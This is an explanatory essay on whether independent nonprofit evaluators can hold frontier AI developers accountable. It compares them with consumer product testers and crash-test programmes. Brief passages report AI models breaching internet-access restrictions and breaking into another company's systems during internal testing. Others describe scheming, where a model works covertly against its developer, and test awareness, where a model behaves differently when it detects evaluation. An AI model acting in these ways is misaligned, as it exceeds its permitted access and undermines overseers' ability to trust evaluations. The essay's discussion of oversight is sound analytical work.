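# Can independent civil society evaluators hold frontier AI developers accountable?

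## What outside evaluators do and what accountability requires

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They test their own models for faults and dangerous abilities, decide when a model is safe enough to release, and write most of the reports that everyone else relies on. A growing number of nonprofits, academics and campaign groups also test these models and grade the companies. Hardly any of these outsiders have a legal right to information or the legal power to stop the companies from doing anything. Whether they can hold the companies accountable depends on what they can find out and who acts on it.

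A developer knows its model better than anyone else does, so it is sensible for it to do some of the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why self-testing is not enough. A company cannot foresee every way in which the public will use or misuse its model. It is also competing with other developers while it decides how much caution is enough, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Outsiders have few reliable ways to check the results. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get the same access as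 an ordinary user, and that company reports often leave out how outside testers worked, and sometimes who they were.

### Evaluation, audit, accountability

An evaluation tests what a product or model does, or how risky it is. For example, an evaluator might ask a chatbot five hundred medical questions and count the dangerous answers. An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information the public cannot see. If a developer says its staff review every security alert within a day, an auditor asks for the logs and checks whether they did.

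Neither certifies that a system is safe. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute was renamed in February 2025, says the science is too young for evaluations to give confident assurance of safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still reports little consensus on how far outside assessments should extend or what should be done with the results.

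*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition can also be applied to AI developers. Some scholars thought explanation and debate were enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. Posting a long safety report online therefore makes a developer more transparent, but doesn't by itself make it accountable.

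Bovens adds that the forum need not impose the consequences itself, which matters for groups without legal power. An ombudsman or audit office, for example, exposes waste and recommends improvements, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. But Bovens left open whether charities and interest groups are full accountability forums, since they often cannot impose any sanction and those they criticise may not feel obliged to reply.

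### Who the outsiders are

A civil society evaluator is a nonprofit, academic group or campaign organisation that tests or grades products or companies and is part of neither government nor industry. Government institutes do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, exists to inform governments and can draw on national security expertise. Brundage and colleagues credit it and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. Commercial testers sell their services, often to the company they are testing, and may want repeat business from it. These categories overlap, because a nonprofit that works on a developer's premises and under its contract faces some of the same difficulties as a commercial tester.

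METR is a nonprofit that assesses risks inside AI companies. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. SecureBio focuses on biological risks, and AVERI works on standards for audits. In the autumn of 2026, several developers promised outsiders far more access than before. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team, along with work by SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

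### Four links from a flaw to a change

For an outside evaluator to change what a developer does, the evaluator must find something and be able to publish it. Someone with power over the company must then notice, and the company must face consequences or change its conduct.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) similarly describes accountability as a set of states with a probability attached to each step, from a request for an explanation through debate to judgement and sanction. For outside evaluators, the chain has to start earlier because they must first get the evidence themselves. If each of four links held 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about a quarter of flaws (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24) would lead to a penalty or a change.

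Strength at one link may not make up for weakness at another. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which affected people, campaigners, workers or regulators made demands over an AI system. Its five factors differ somewhat from the four links: how clearly a harm can be traced to a culprit, how visible the coalition is, how much the target would lose by giving in, how the challengers frame the problem, and whether anyone can enforce a result. The paper concludes that "a deficit in one cannot be offset by a surplus in another". It selected cases that had drawn public attention, and many concern welfare algorithms or face recognition rather than frontier models, so it supports the view that every link is needed but doesn't show how likely a challenge to a frontier developer is to succeed.

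A hypothetical case shows how these links can fail. Late in a long conversation, a popular chatbot tells people who take the blood thinner warfarin that they can safely take aspirin for a headache. Combining the two drugs could cause serious bleeding. A nonprofit with six staff suspects that the chatbot gives bad advice about medicines.

The nonprofit may not find the flaw, because it can only afford to test single questions and the chatbot answers those well. Alternatively, the company may recognise the testers' account and correct only the answers to their questions.

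Suppose the six testers do find the failure. They had signed an agreement to get more access to the chatbot, and it lets the company remove confidential material from any report. The company's lawyers consider the failure rate confidential. Even if the testers had signed nothing, a letter from the company about its terms of service might have been enough to stop them from publishing, since they could not afford a lawsuit.

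Suppose the evaluators publish their report. Only one journalist tries the same conversation with the chatbot, and it gives a correct warning because the company updated it two days earlier. No hospital, pharmacists' body or regulator acts on the report.

Suppose the newspapers run the story after all. The company thanks the nonprofit and adds a warning about warfarin and aspirin, but leaves the same fault in place for a dozen other drugs. It keeps its customers, and no authority has the power to ask about the other drugs. Pi and colleagues catalogued six responses: making small concessions like this one, denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting who may complain and where, defending the algorithm, and keeping information secret.

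A real case had a better outcome. When a user complained about a wellness chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, a vice-president of the charity accused the user of making it up. Publicity and confirming evidence followed, and the charity shut the chatbot down within the year. But the harm and the responsible party were obvious, and the charity had a cheap alternative. Withdrawing its main product would cost a frontier developer more.

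Accountability can also work before any verdict is given. Bovens observed that actors anticipate a bad verdict and adjust beforehand. A developer that repairs a fault because a tester might find it leaves no public trace, so counting only the companies that faced consequences for a bad result will understate testers' influence by an amount that is hard to estimate.

### How a bad result reaches the company

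Buyers can switch to another developer if they hear of an evaluation's result and have an alternative. Businesses and governments spend the most, and they could require outside assessment in their purchasing terms. Brundage and colleagues cite the product-safety tester Underwriters Laboratories as a sign that manufacturers will pay for certification if customers avoid uncertified goods.

Press coverage does some direct damage to developers. Bovens counts even having to explain oneself in front of television cameras as a consequence. More often, coverage matters because it alerts others. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, restricted minors' access to chats after media scrutiny and pressure from regulators, before any of the individual lawsuits against it were resolved.

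When a developer gets a bad evaluation result, investors can charge it more for capital, and insurers can raise its premiums or refuse cover. So far this is mostly a hope. Some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether, and Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers will struggle to tell careful developers from careless ones until audits give them standard data.

Regulators and courts can compel companies to act, but only where they can enforce their decisions. Pi and colleagues compare two disputes that both had active campaigns and solid evidence of harm. Authors who sued Anthropic over copyright obtained a $1.5 billion settlement that also required the company to destroy pirated datasets. Several European authorities fined the face-recognition company Clearview AI, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction because it is a US firm with no European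 presence.

A company's own staff can also put pressure on it. Employee protests ended Google's work on Project Maven, a US military programme. Later protests over Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, failed because the contract barred Google from withdrawing its services. Neither campaign began with a test result, so the two cases are evidence of what staff can do about a grievance, but little evidence of how they would treat an evaluator's report.

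### Why a toaster is easier

A magazine can test a toaster by buying one in a shop, without the maker's knowledge or permission. Evaluators can test a chatbot the same way if anyone can subscribe to it, but they cannot do this with a model the developer has not released. Some of the worst risks may lie in such models. Developers use their strongest models internally before the public sees them. They may keep some for internal use only, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers.

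During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version shortly before release could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Such a test also leaves out the company's monitoring and internal controls, on which the risk partly depends.

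Outside evaluators can't buy access to an unreleased model, so they need the developer's permission to test it, and the developer can set terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public facts the public version could include.

Unlike a toaster, a chatbot can also change after it is tested, because its developer can alter it overnight without telling anyone. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading "within days or weeks". The AI Security Institute lists model updates and added tools, such as web search, as reasons to test again. It also lists inventions by third parties, because new software built around an old model can make it more capable without any action by the developer. The institute's quickest round of tests took one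 to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and its most thorough took several weeks, so even a careful result can be out of date by the time it appears.

### Six questions

Six facts about an evaluator's position do much to decide which links hold, for toasters and cars as well as for AI.

1. Who pays the evaluator? Money from the company under test creates a conflict of interest, a financial or personal tie that could bias the evaluator's judgement. API credits, meaning free use of a company's models in place of money, raise a milder version of the same worry. The standing warning comes from financial auditing, where Brundage and colleagues connect failures such as Enron with auditors who drew most of their revenue from a few large clients.

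2. Who grants access? Access is what an evaluator may see or use, from the public product to unreleased models, internal records and staff. An evaluator that buys the product needs nobody's permission but sees only what customers see, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites studies suggesting that tests of a model's outputs alone miss risks.

3. Who controls publication? Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Those are real reasons, and they are also convenient ones. A common compromise is a redaction right, the company's contractual power to remove its non-public information from an evaluator's report. Charnock and colleagues would define that right narrowly and have the evaluator state whether the cuts affect the conclusions.

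4. Can the maker prepare for the test? Gaming means improving a test result without improving the quality that the test should measure. AI adds a complication called test awareness: a model may recognise that someone is evaluating it and behave differently, so a result can flatter the product even when the maker has done nothing to arrange it.

5. What legal risk does the evaluator run? At the 2024 workshop the AI auditor and researcher Deborah Raji named the lack of protection against retaliation as one of the barriers auditors face. Many speakers there wanted a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits, prosecution or account bans.

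6. What follows from a bad result? For evaluators working inside a developer, Charnock and colleagues list possible destinations for a serious concern: a senior safety employee, the board, a government body, or no fixed destination at all. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes from an organisation that wants this kind of access and is enthusiastic about it. It warns all the same that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight when developers make their decisions.

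## Consumer Reports and Stiftung Warentest: product tests paid for by readers

Since 1936, Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit long called Consumers Union, has tested toasters, cars and most other things that households buy. It has no legal power over manufacturers, but they care enough about its ratings to advertise the good ones and occasionally sue over the bad ones.

Consumer Reports has its staff and anonymous "secret shoppers" buy every product it rates, paying full price at the same shops as everyone else, according to its *Research & Testing*. It accepts no free samples and carries no advertising. A manufacturer therefore can't refuse it access, pick an unusually good specimen for testing, or punish a bad review by withdrawing adverts.

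Manufacturers can still prepare for the tests in a general way, and some of their quality departments try to meet Consumer Reports' standards. This is harmless and even useful where a test resembles ordinary use, because a washing machine designed to score well has to wash clothes well. It becomes gaming only where the test differs from ordinary use.

### Where the money comes from

Consumer Reports took in $244.4 million in the year to May 2025, according to its *Financials*. About 85% came from subscriptions and other sales, and 13% from donations. It had 4.59 million members, roughly 5% fewer than a year earlier, and its sales averaged about $45 per member. Its tax return, *Form 990 2024*, lists 657 employees for 2023. With so many small payers, no single one can influence a rating by threatening to leave, as Enron could with its auditors.

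Consumer Reports does get some money from manufacturers. For decades it forbade companies to mention its ratings in adverts. Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024) reports that from about 2016 brands could pay to reproduce whole articles on their websites, and that since 2021 the makers of recommended products have been able to buy the right to show a "CR Recommended" mark in their adverts. Each advert must carry a code that links to a short review of the product's strengths and faults. When it launched the mark, Consumer Reports (2021) said it would revoke a recommendation if a product became unsafe or started to underperform. It also sells test and survey data to manufacturers and others, which brought in $4.2 million in the year to May 2024.

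These payments create a mild conflict of interest, because Consumer Reports can earn a fee for the mark only if it gives a product a good rating. The organisation won't disclose what brands pay. The data sales, at least, make up less than 2% of its revenue, and it would be foolish to risk $208 million of sales, mostly to readers, for a few million from brands. Still, Consumer Reports' *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness* exaggerates slightly in describing the organisation as funded "entirely by members and donors".

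The German federal government set up Stiftung Warentest, the country's best-known product tester, as a foundation in Berlin in 1964. It too buys products anonymously in shops, and its magazines, *test* and *Finanztest*, carry no advertising. Most of its income comes from selling the magazines and its online results. The rest has come from a government-funded endowment and from public grants that compensate it for not carrying advertising. Since 2013, manufacturers have also had to buy a licence to print its verdict on their packaging.

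Public money carries its own risk, because a ministry could in principle cut an annual grant after a test result embarrassed a large German employer. An endowment reduces that risk, because a government cannot easily take the capital back. It also makes a tester less dependent on its readers, which matters when readership is falling.

### The Suzuki Samurai

The most serious challenge to Consumers Union's work was Suzuki's lawsuit over its review of a small off-road vehicle. The fullest account is in *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (2003), a set of opinions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

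By 1988 Suzuki had sold about 150,000 Samurais in the United States. Journalists had already reported that the Samurai tended to tip over, and a Consumers Union employee had rolled one onto its side at 15 miles an hour on a snowy gravel road while breaking it in. On 20 April Consumers Union tested the Samurai and three rivals on a course it had used since 1973, in which the driver swerves left around an obstacle and then back into lane. Two of its test drivers made 37 runs in the Samurai without trouble, and one of them rated it above the three rivals. The technical director, R. David Pittle, who was not a test driver, then drove it himself, and it went up on two wheels on his tenth run.

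The head of car testing laid out a tighter course to reproduce what Pittle had done. Drivers now had to start turning 50 feet before the obstacle instead of 60, and the obstacle stood three feet further to the left. On 26 April the Samurai tipped onto its outriggers, the extra wheels that stop a test car from rolling over. One driver needed fifteen runs to tip it and another needed two. A newer version of the Samurai tipped twice more on 12 May. No other vehicle tipped on the tighter course. In July the magazine rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable", under the headline "Warning: The Suzuki rolls over too easily".

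Sales plummeted, and Suzuki stopped selling the model in 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*. Suzuki sued for $60 million in April 1996, after the magazine recalled the episode in its sixtieth-anniversary issue with a picture caption saying that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". The company had not sued over the original article.

### What Suzuki had to prove

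Suzuki sued for product disparagement, which means publishing a false statement that damages a product's reputation. (Defamation concerns the reputation of a person or company.) Both sides accepted that Suzuki, as a public figure, had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The term does not mean ill will. An honest mistake does not qualify, and bias or a wish to sell magazines is not enough by itself. The evidence must also be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

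Suzuki argued that Consumers Union had rigged the test. A former employee testified that before the Samurai had tipped, the magazine's editorial director, Irwin Landau, told a driver, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." Consumers Union then changed a course it had used for fifteen years, and staff sounded pleased on videotape when the Samurai tipped on the new one. *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, lists ten such points, including Suzuki's claim that Landau drafted the damning article before the other vehicles had finished their runs. At the press conference, Pittle called the tighter course "benign", a description he later conceded was inaccurate. As a possible motive, Suzuki pointed to the roughly $30 million Consumers Union had spent on a new headquarters and its later use of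 the Samurai story in appeals for donations.

Consumers Union replied that the press reports and the accident on the gravel road gave it good reason to look harder at the Samurai. Its article had told readers that the course had changed and that the first person to tip the vehicle did not normally drive it. In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2003), Consumers Union added that the staff had also cheered uneventful runs by Pittle, that nobody had told any employee to skew the test, and that the only witness to Landau's remark was a disaffected former colleague. It also said that more than 200 people had died in Samurai rollovers.

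The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, and Consumers Union disagreed about how dangerous the Samurai was on real roads. In September 1988 NHTSA found that the Samurai's rollover record was within the range of most similar vehicles and said that the magazine's test procedures had no scientific basis. Consumers Union replied that the regulator appeared to have counted only fatal rollovers. It said that the Samurai had rolled over in 64% of its single-vehicle accidents in a wider federal database, more than double the average for sport-utility vehicles.

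The track results are fairly strong evidence that the Samurai was worse than its rivals at one manoeuvre. They are weaker evidence that it was more likely to roll over in general, because the testers had designed the course around a manoeuvre that the Samurai had already failed. NHTSA later pointed out that a course tuned to one vehicle may not be the worst case for another. A rival might have tipped on a course designed around its own weak spot.

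### Eight years in court

The trial judge, Alicemarie Stotler, dismissed the case in May 2000 because she thought no reasonable jury could find that Suzuki had good enough evidence of deliberate or reckless falsehood. She did not have to decide whether the Samurai was stable or whether the test was sound.

In June 2002 two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel revived the case. They held that the court had to read the evidence in Suzuki's favour at this stage, and that a jury could reasonably believe Consumers Union had rigged its testing, though they did not find that it had. They also thought Consumers Union had answered most of NHTSA's criticisms properly, but had never dealt with the complaint that its results depended too much on the driver.

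Consumers Union asked the full court to rehear the case and lost by 13 votes to 11, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court denies review of Suzuki v. Consumers Union* (2003). Judge Alex Kozinski wrote an angry dissent for the eleven. He argued that Consumers Union had published its method, so readers could judge the result for themselves. In his view, even a rating based on a Ouija board would deserve protection if the magazine had said so. He warned that if a company could force a trial despite such disclosure, its lawyers could pick apart any review in front of a jury.

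Kozinski's argument works well for the 1988 article, which ran to some 6,500 words, but less well for the later statements. Susan Graber, one of the two judges in the panel's majority, thought that only two of the dozens of disputed statements should go to a jury, and both dated from 1996. One was the anniversary caption containing the word "easily", and the other was a sentence in a background paper about why Consumers Union had designed the tighter course. Kozinski replied that readers would understand the caption in light of the original article, but someone leafing through an anniversary issue eight years later may well not have read or remembered that article.

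The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 3 November 2003, which cleared the way for a trial, but the two sides settled in July 2004. Consumers Union paid no money and made no retraction. It agreed to a joint statement that the word "easily" had referred to severe turns in certain tests, not to everyday driving. It also promised not to mention the tests in advertising or fundraising, though it could still write about them in the magazine.

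Both sides claimed a limited victory. A lawyer who had supported Suzuki's right to a trial told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that plaintiffs like Suzuki often want a public statement more than money (*Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit*, 2004). The Committee reported that Consumers Union had spent more than $5 million on its defence by late 2003, though the case never reached a jury.

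### Isuzu and Sharper Image

Isuzu, another Japanese carmaker, did go to trial. It sued after the magazine gave its Trooper a bad rating in 1996 for tipping up in the same kind of manoeuvre. In 1999 a judge refused to dismiss the case, relying heavily on NHTSA's criticisms of the earlier test. In April 2000 the jury found that some of the magazine's statements about the Trooper were false, but it awarded Isuzu no damages. Kozinski cited a newspaper estimate that by September 1999 Consumers Union had spent more than $10 million on the Suzuki and Isuzu cases together, and the two carmakers had spent more than $25 million.

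The third case was much shorter. In 2003 the retailer Sharper Image sued Consumers Union over reviews that called its Ionic Breeze air cleaner ineffective, and Consumers Union used California's anti-SLAPP law in its defense. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit that a company brings mainly to silence a critic. The law lets the critic ask for dismissal at the start, and the company must then show that it will probably win. If it cannot, it must pay the critic's legal fees.

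A federal judge dismissed Sharper Image's suit against Consumers Union in November 2004, about fourteen months after it began. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Libel suit over Sharper Image product review dismissed* (2004), Sharper Image had not shown a reasonable probability of proving any of the statements false, so the judge never had to consider what Consumers Union's staff had believed or intended. Those questions had taken up years in Suzuki's case. Consumers Union had never paid damages in a product-defamation case by 2004, but early dismissal still matters to testers with little money, including the people who now risk lawsuits for testing AI systems, because they could run out of money before a verdict in their favor.

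### How German law treats a tester

German courts look more closely at how the tester worked. In 1975 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a ski-binding maker's complaint against Stiftung Warentest. It held that a tester has wide latitude in choosing what to examine and how to weigh the results, provided that the test is neutral and competent, the tester is trying to be objective, and the conclusions are defensible. A manufacturer cannot win merely by showing that another method would have been better.

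This standard demands more of the tester than American law does. A rating made with a Ouija board, Kozinski's example, would fail it. But a careful tester can tell fairly well whether it meets the standard, and a dispute is less likely to depend on whether somebody cheered at a test track.

This latitude covers judgements much more than statements of fact. In late 2013 *test* gave a Ritter Sport hazelnut chocolate the grade "mangelhaft", the lowest on its scale. The chocolate was labelled as having natural flavouring, but the foundation's laboratory had found piperonal, which smells a little like vanilla, and the magazine told readers that it was chemically produced. Piperonal also occurs in plants, however, and Ritter's supplier insisted that its own came from a natural source. The laboratory's finding that the chocolate contained piperonal did not establish how the piperonal had been made.

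The chocolate maker Ritter won an injunction against Stiftung Warentest in Munich, and the city's higher regional court upheld it in September 2014. The foundation lost because it had presented an inference about the manufacturing process as a laboratory finding. It would have run little legal risk if it had marked the chocolate down for its taste. AI evaluators could make the same mistake by treating a chatbot's dangerous answers as proof that the developer trained it carelessly. They can report the answers as fact, but the claim about training needs separate evidence.

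### When the tester is wrong

Testers who are independent of manufacturers can still make mistakes. In January 2007 Consumer Reports announced that most of the infant car seats it had tested had failed, some disastrously, in simulated frontal crashes at 35 miles an hour and side crashes at 38.

NHTSA tested the car seats at the side-impact speed that Consumer Reports had given, and the seats stayed in their bases. The agency concluded that the magazine's side-impact tests had simulated being struck at more than 70 miles an hour. An outside laboratory had run those tests, and the magazine's staff had not noticed the error.

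Consumer Reports withdrew the article about two weeks after publishing it, apologised, and asked outside experts to find out what had gone wrong. The error came to light only because the regulator could buy the same seats and crash them again. Outsiders can check a published test of a product on general sale, but usually only the developer can check an evaluation of an unreleased AI model done under a confidentiality agreement.

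### What a rating can change

The Samurai test eventually influenced a rule. NHTSA had long preferred to estimate rollover risk from a vehicle's measurements, such as its width and the height of its centre of gravity. Consumers Union (CU) argued that the agency should also test vehicles by driving them. In 2000 Congress passed the TREAD Act, which ordered NHTSA to develop a driving test for rollovers, and the agency acknowledged that this requirement "reflects CU's concern". In July 2001 it listed CU's double lane change among the tests it might use. In October 2002 it proposed different manoeuvres, still with human drivers.

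Consumers Union deserves only part of the credit for the Act. Congress passed it twelve years after the Samurai article, mainly because of a scandal over Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers, many of which had rolled over when a tyre failed. The magazine had been making its case for years, and the scandal gave Congress a reason to act on it.

Products can change much faster. In May 2018 Consumer Reports declined to recommend Tesla's Model 3 because it took 152 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour, more than a full-size pickup truck needs. Within days, Tesla sent its cars an over-the-air software update. Consumer Reports retested the same car before the end of the month. It stopped in 133 feet, and the magazine recommended the Model 3. There is little doubt about the cause in this case, since the same tester measured the same car before and after, and Tesla said publicly that it was fixing the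 problem.

Other successes are harder to judge. Consumer Reports notes that the Bugaboo Giraffe high chair was recalled in June 2025, one day after the organization urged the federal product-safety agency to act. By then, 13 injuries had been reported. Companies and regulators rarely arrange a recall overnight, so this one was probably already being prepared.

### What the model needs

Consumer Reports needs many readers who each pay a little, and they pay because the results help them choose a dishwasher or a car. Some would surely pay for similar advice about chatbots. The organisation has examined six AI voice-cloning tools and found that four lacked meaningful safeguards against copying someone's voice without consent. It is harder to see who would subscribe to learn whether a frontier model could help somebody make a dangerous virus. Readers could not protect themselves by choosing a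 different model, and most of the victims would never have been customers. Somebody else would have to pay for that testing, as insurers do for some American crash tests.

The product also has to be on sale, which rules out unreleased AI models. Ideally, testers can buy it anonymously. If a tester pays cash for a kettle, the manufacturer doesn't know it is being tested. A chatbot subscription is less private because the questions go to the developer's own computers.

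Finally, the tester must be able to afford a long legal fight with a richer opponent. Consumers Union paid its lawyers for eight years and kept publishing. Today it has net assets of $331 million. A nonprofit with six staff, like the one in the warfarin example, would probably have had to withdraw its report within months of Suzuki's first filing, however good its test was.

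## Crash-test ratings: Euro NCAP and the US insurers' institute

Crash tests are expensive. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) uses up to four cars for each assessment. In its first twenty years it published more than 630 ratings and spent over €160 million on testing, not counting the cars, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. That is roughly €250,000 a rating, which magazine sales alone would struggle to cover. Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and carmakers pay for Euro NCAP's tests. In the United States, car insurers pay for the tests run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

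### The first seven cars

In the mid-1990s every new car sold in Europe had to pass basic crash tests required by law, but nobody published the results, so buyers could not compare models. Road Safety Awards' *The European New Car Assessment Programme* reports that the law had not changed significantly for almost twenty years. Drivers who wore seat belts were still being seriously injured because car bodies deformed around them, and carmakers were resisting stricter tests, according to *Euro NCAP Crash Tests* by The AA, a British motoring club that helped found the programme.

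Euro NCAP published its first results on 4 February 1997, for seven small hatchbacks. In one test, a car hit a crushable barrier at 40 miles an hour, with the barrier overlapping 40% of its front. In the other, a trolley struck the driver's door at 30 miles an hour. Out of a maximum of four stars, the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three, the Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio got two, and the Rover 100, a top seller, got one.

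Carmakers criticized the tests as so severe that no car could earn four stars, but the Volvo S40 did so five months later. Five months is too short to design a car, so the S40's result is better evidence that carmakers were wrong about what was possible than that the ratings had already made cars safer. Rover also withdrew the 100 from sale within months, but that car was a descendant of the 1980 Austin Metro and might have been discontinued soon anyway.

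As four-star cars became common, Euro NCAP added a fifth star, which the Renault Laguna earned in June 2001. According to the European Commission, the Renault Modus earned five stars in November 2004, after sceptics had suggested that this was too much to ask of a small hatchback. At Euro NCAP's tenth anniversary, Fiat's chief executive congratulated it on behalf of European carmakers.

### Who pays

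Neither Euro NCAP nor IIHS is purely a civil society body. The UK Department for Transport and the Transport Research Laboratory launched Euro NCAP, according to RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?*. Other early backers included the Swedish government, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, and an international consumer-testing group. IIHS is a nonprofit, but all its funding comes from insurers rather than from the carmakers whose vehicles it rates.

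According to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*, each Euro NCAP member pays for the assessment of at least one model a year, and carmakers can pay for assessments of their own cars. This creates a conflict of interest that Consumer Reports avoids by buying everything itself. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), in force since January 2026, has rules to limit it. Whoever pays for an assessment normally chooses the laboratory, but no make may go to the same one more than three times in a row. If a model is already on sale, Euro NCAP generally buys it anonymously from dealers. If it isn't, Euro NCAP picks cars at random from early production, either at the factory or from a list of identification numbers.

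A carmaker that puts a prototype part in a test car must pay for a new test. It also loses the use of the list for its next two models, and Euro NCAP will not select those cars until at least a month after customers start receiving them. A carmaker cannot permanently prevent a model from being rated by declining to sponsor it or by withdrawing, because a member may pay for the assessment if the car still has no rating six months after the first registrations.

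A carmaker can have a bad Euro NCAP result replaced if it finds the cause, changes the production line, recalls or otherwise updates the cars already sold, and pays for a retest. Euro NCAP then doesn't publish the first result, so buyers never learn of the original failure, but they do get a repaired car. Most AI evaluators can't offer the public as good an outcome when a developer asks them to leave something out.

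IIHS began in 1959, when three insurance associations set it up to support other people's work on road safety. It became a research organisation ten years later, opened its own test centre in 1992 and issued its first crash ratings in 1995, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. It is now supported by more than 100 insurers, which together write 94% of America's private car liability premiums. Each pays in proportion to its premiums, as IIHS's *Membership* explains. This arrangement solves the problem that most insurers would not fund tests alone, because safer cars would also reduce their competitors' claims.

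Insurers' interests largely match the public's because insurers pay when people are hurt, including, through liability cover, people outside the policyholder's car. The match is imperfect because some of the most common claims are for low-speed reversing crashes, which seldom injure anyone seriously. IIHS (2025) says it rates systems that prevent these crashes only "as time permits", because its main purpose is to save lives. Insurers would have the same reason to pay for tests of AI models only if they covered the harm those models cause.

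### Do people survive more often in better-rated cars?

Crash-test results matter only if they predict injuries on real roads. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, tested this by comparing the drivers in two-car crashes, using Swedish police reports from 1994 to 2000. For three-star cars, for example, they divided the number of severe injuries and deaths among drivers of those cars by the number among drivers of the cars those collided with. Because both drivers were in the same collision, the comparison largely controls for its severity.

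The figures were 127 and 208 for three-star cars, a ratio of 0.61, and 135 and 146 for two-star cars, a ratio of 0.92. Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. Some of that advantage came from weight, because the three-star cars were 190 kilograms heavier on average and people in the heavier car are usually hurt less. After a full correction for weight, the ratios were 0.75 for three stars and 0.89 for two, a difference of about 16%. Four-star cars did slightly better still, but that group had only 59 serious crashes. Star ratings made no clear difference to minor injuries.

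Lie worked for the Swedish road administration, which supported Euro NCAP, so outsiders might reasonably want his result checked. A much larger Swedish study, presented in 2019, reached a similar result. *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, used 202,360 two-car crashes from police records and 57,863 injuries reported by hospitals. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of death was 40% lower, plus or minus 16 percentage points.

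IIHS has checked its own ratings in a similar way. In the frontal test it used from 1995, in which the impact covered 40% of the car's front, a good rating was associated with a 46% lower risk of dying in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle, compared with a poor rating. In its original side test, a good rating was associated with a 70% lower risk of dying in a crash on the driver's side, again compared with a poor one.

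The result looks much weaker for a newer test, in which the barrier overlaps only 25% of the vehicle's front. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared driver deaths per police-reported frontal crash from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver characteristics. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of those rated poor. For vehicles rated acceptable, the reduction was 11%, so most of the benefit came from reaching at least an acceptable rating.

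The 12% covers all frontal crashes, because federal databases don't identify the small-overlap ones. In an earlier IIHS study, small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated cars. If the whole benefit fell within that quarter, the better design would have about halved the risk in those crashes. This estimate is rough because a company that builds a strong front corner may also build better airbags.

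None of these researchers assigned cars to drivers at random, and cautious drivers may be more likely to buy safe cars. Still, several studies using different methods reached similar conclusions, and most AI evaluations lack that kind of support. Car-safety researchers can check a rating against thousands of real crashes, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics against which to check an AI evaluation.

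### The side that nobody tested

By 2012 almost every new model earned a good rating in IIHS's 40% test, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. So IIHS introduced the 25% version, which imitates a car clipping a tree, a pole or another vehicle with its front corner. The car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. The barrier misses most of the main front structure, so the passenger compartment takes much more of the force. Only about a tenth of the first vehicles tested earned a good rating, and 40% were rated poor.

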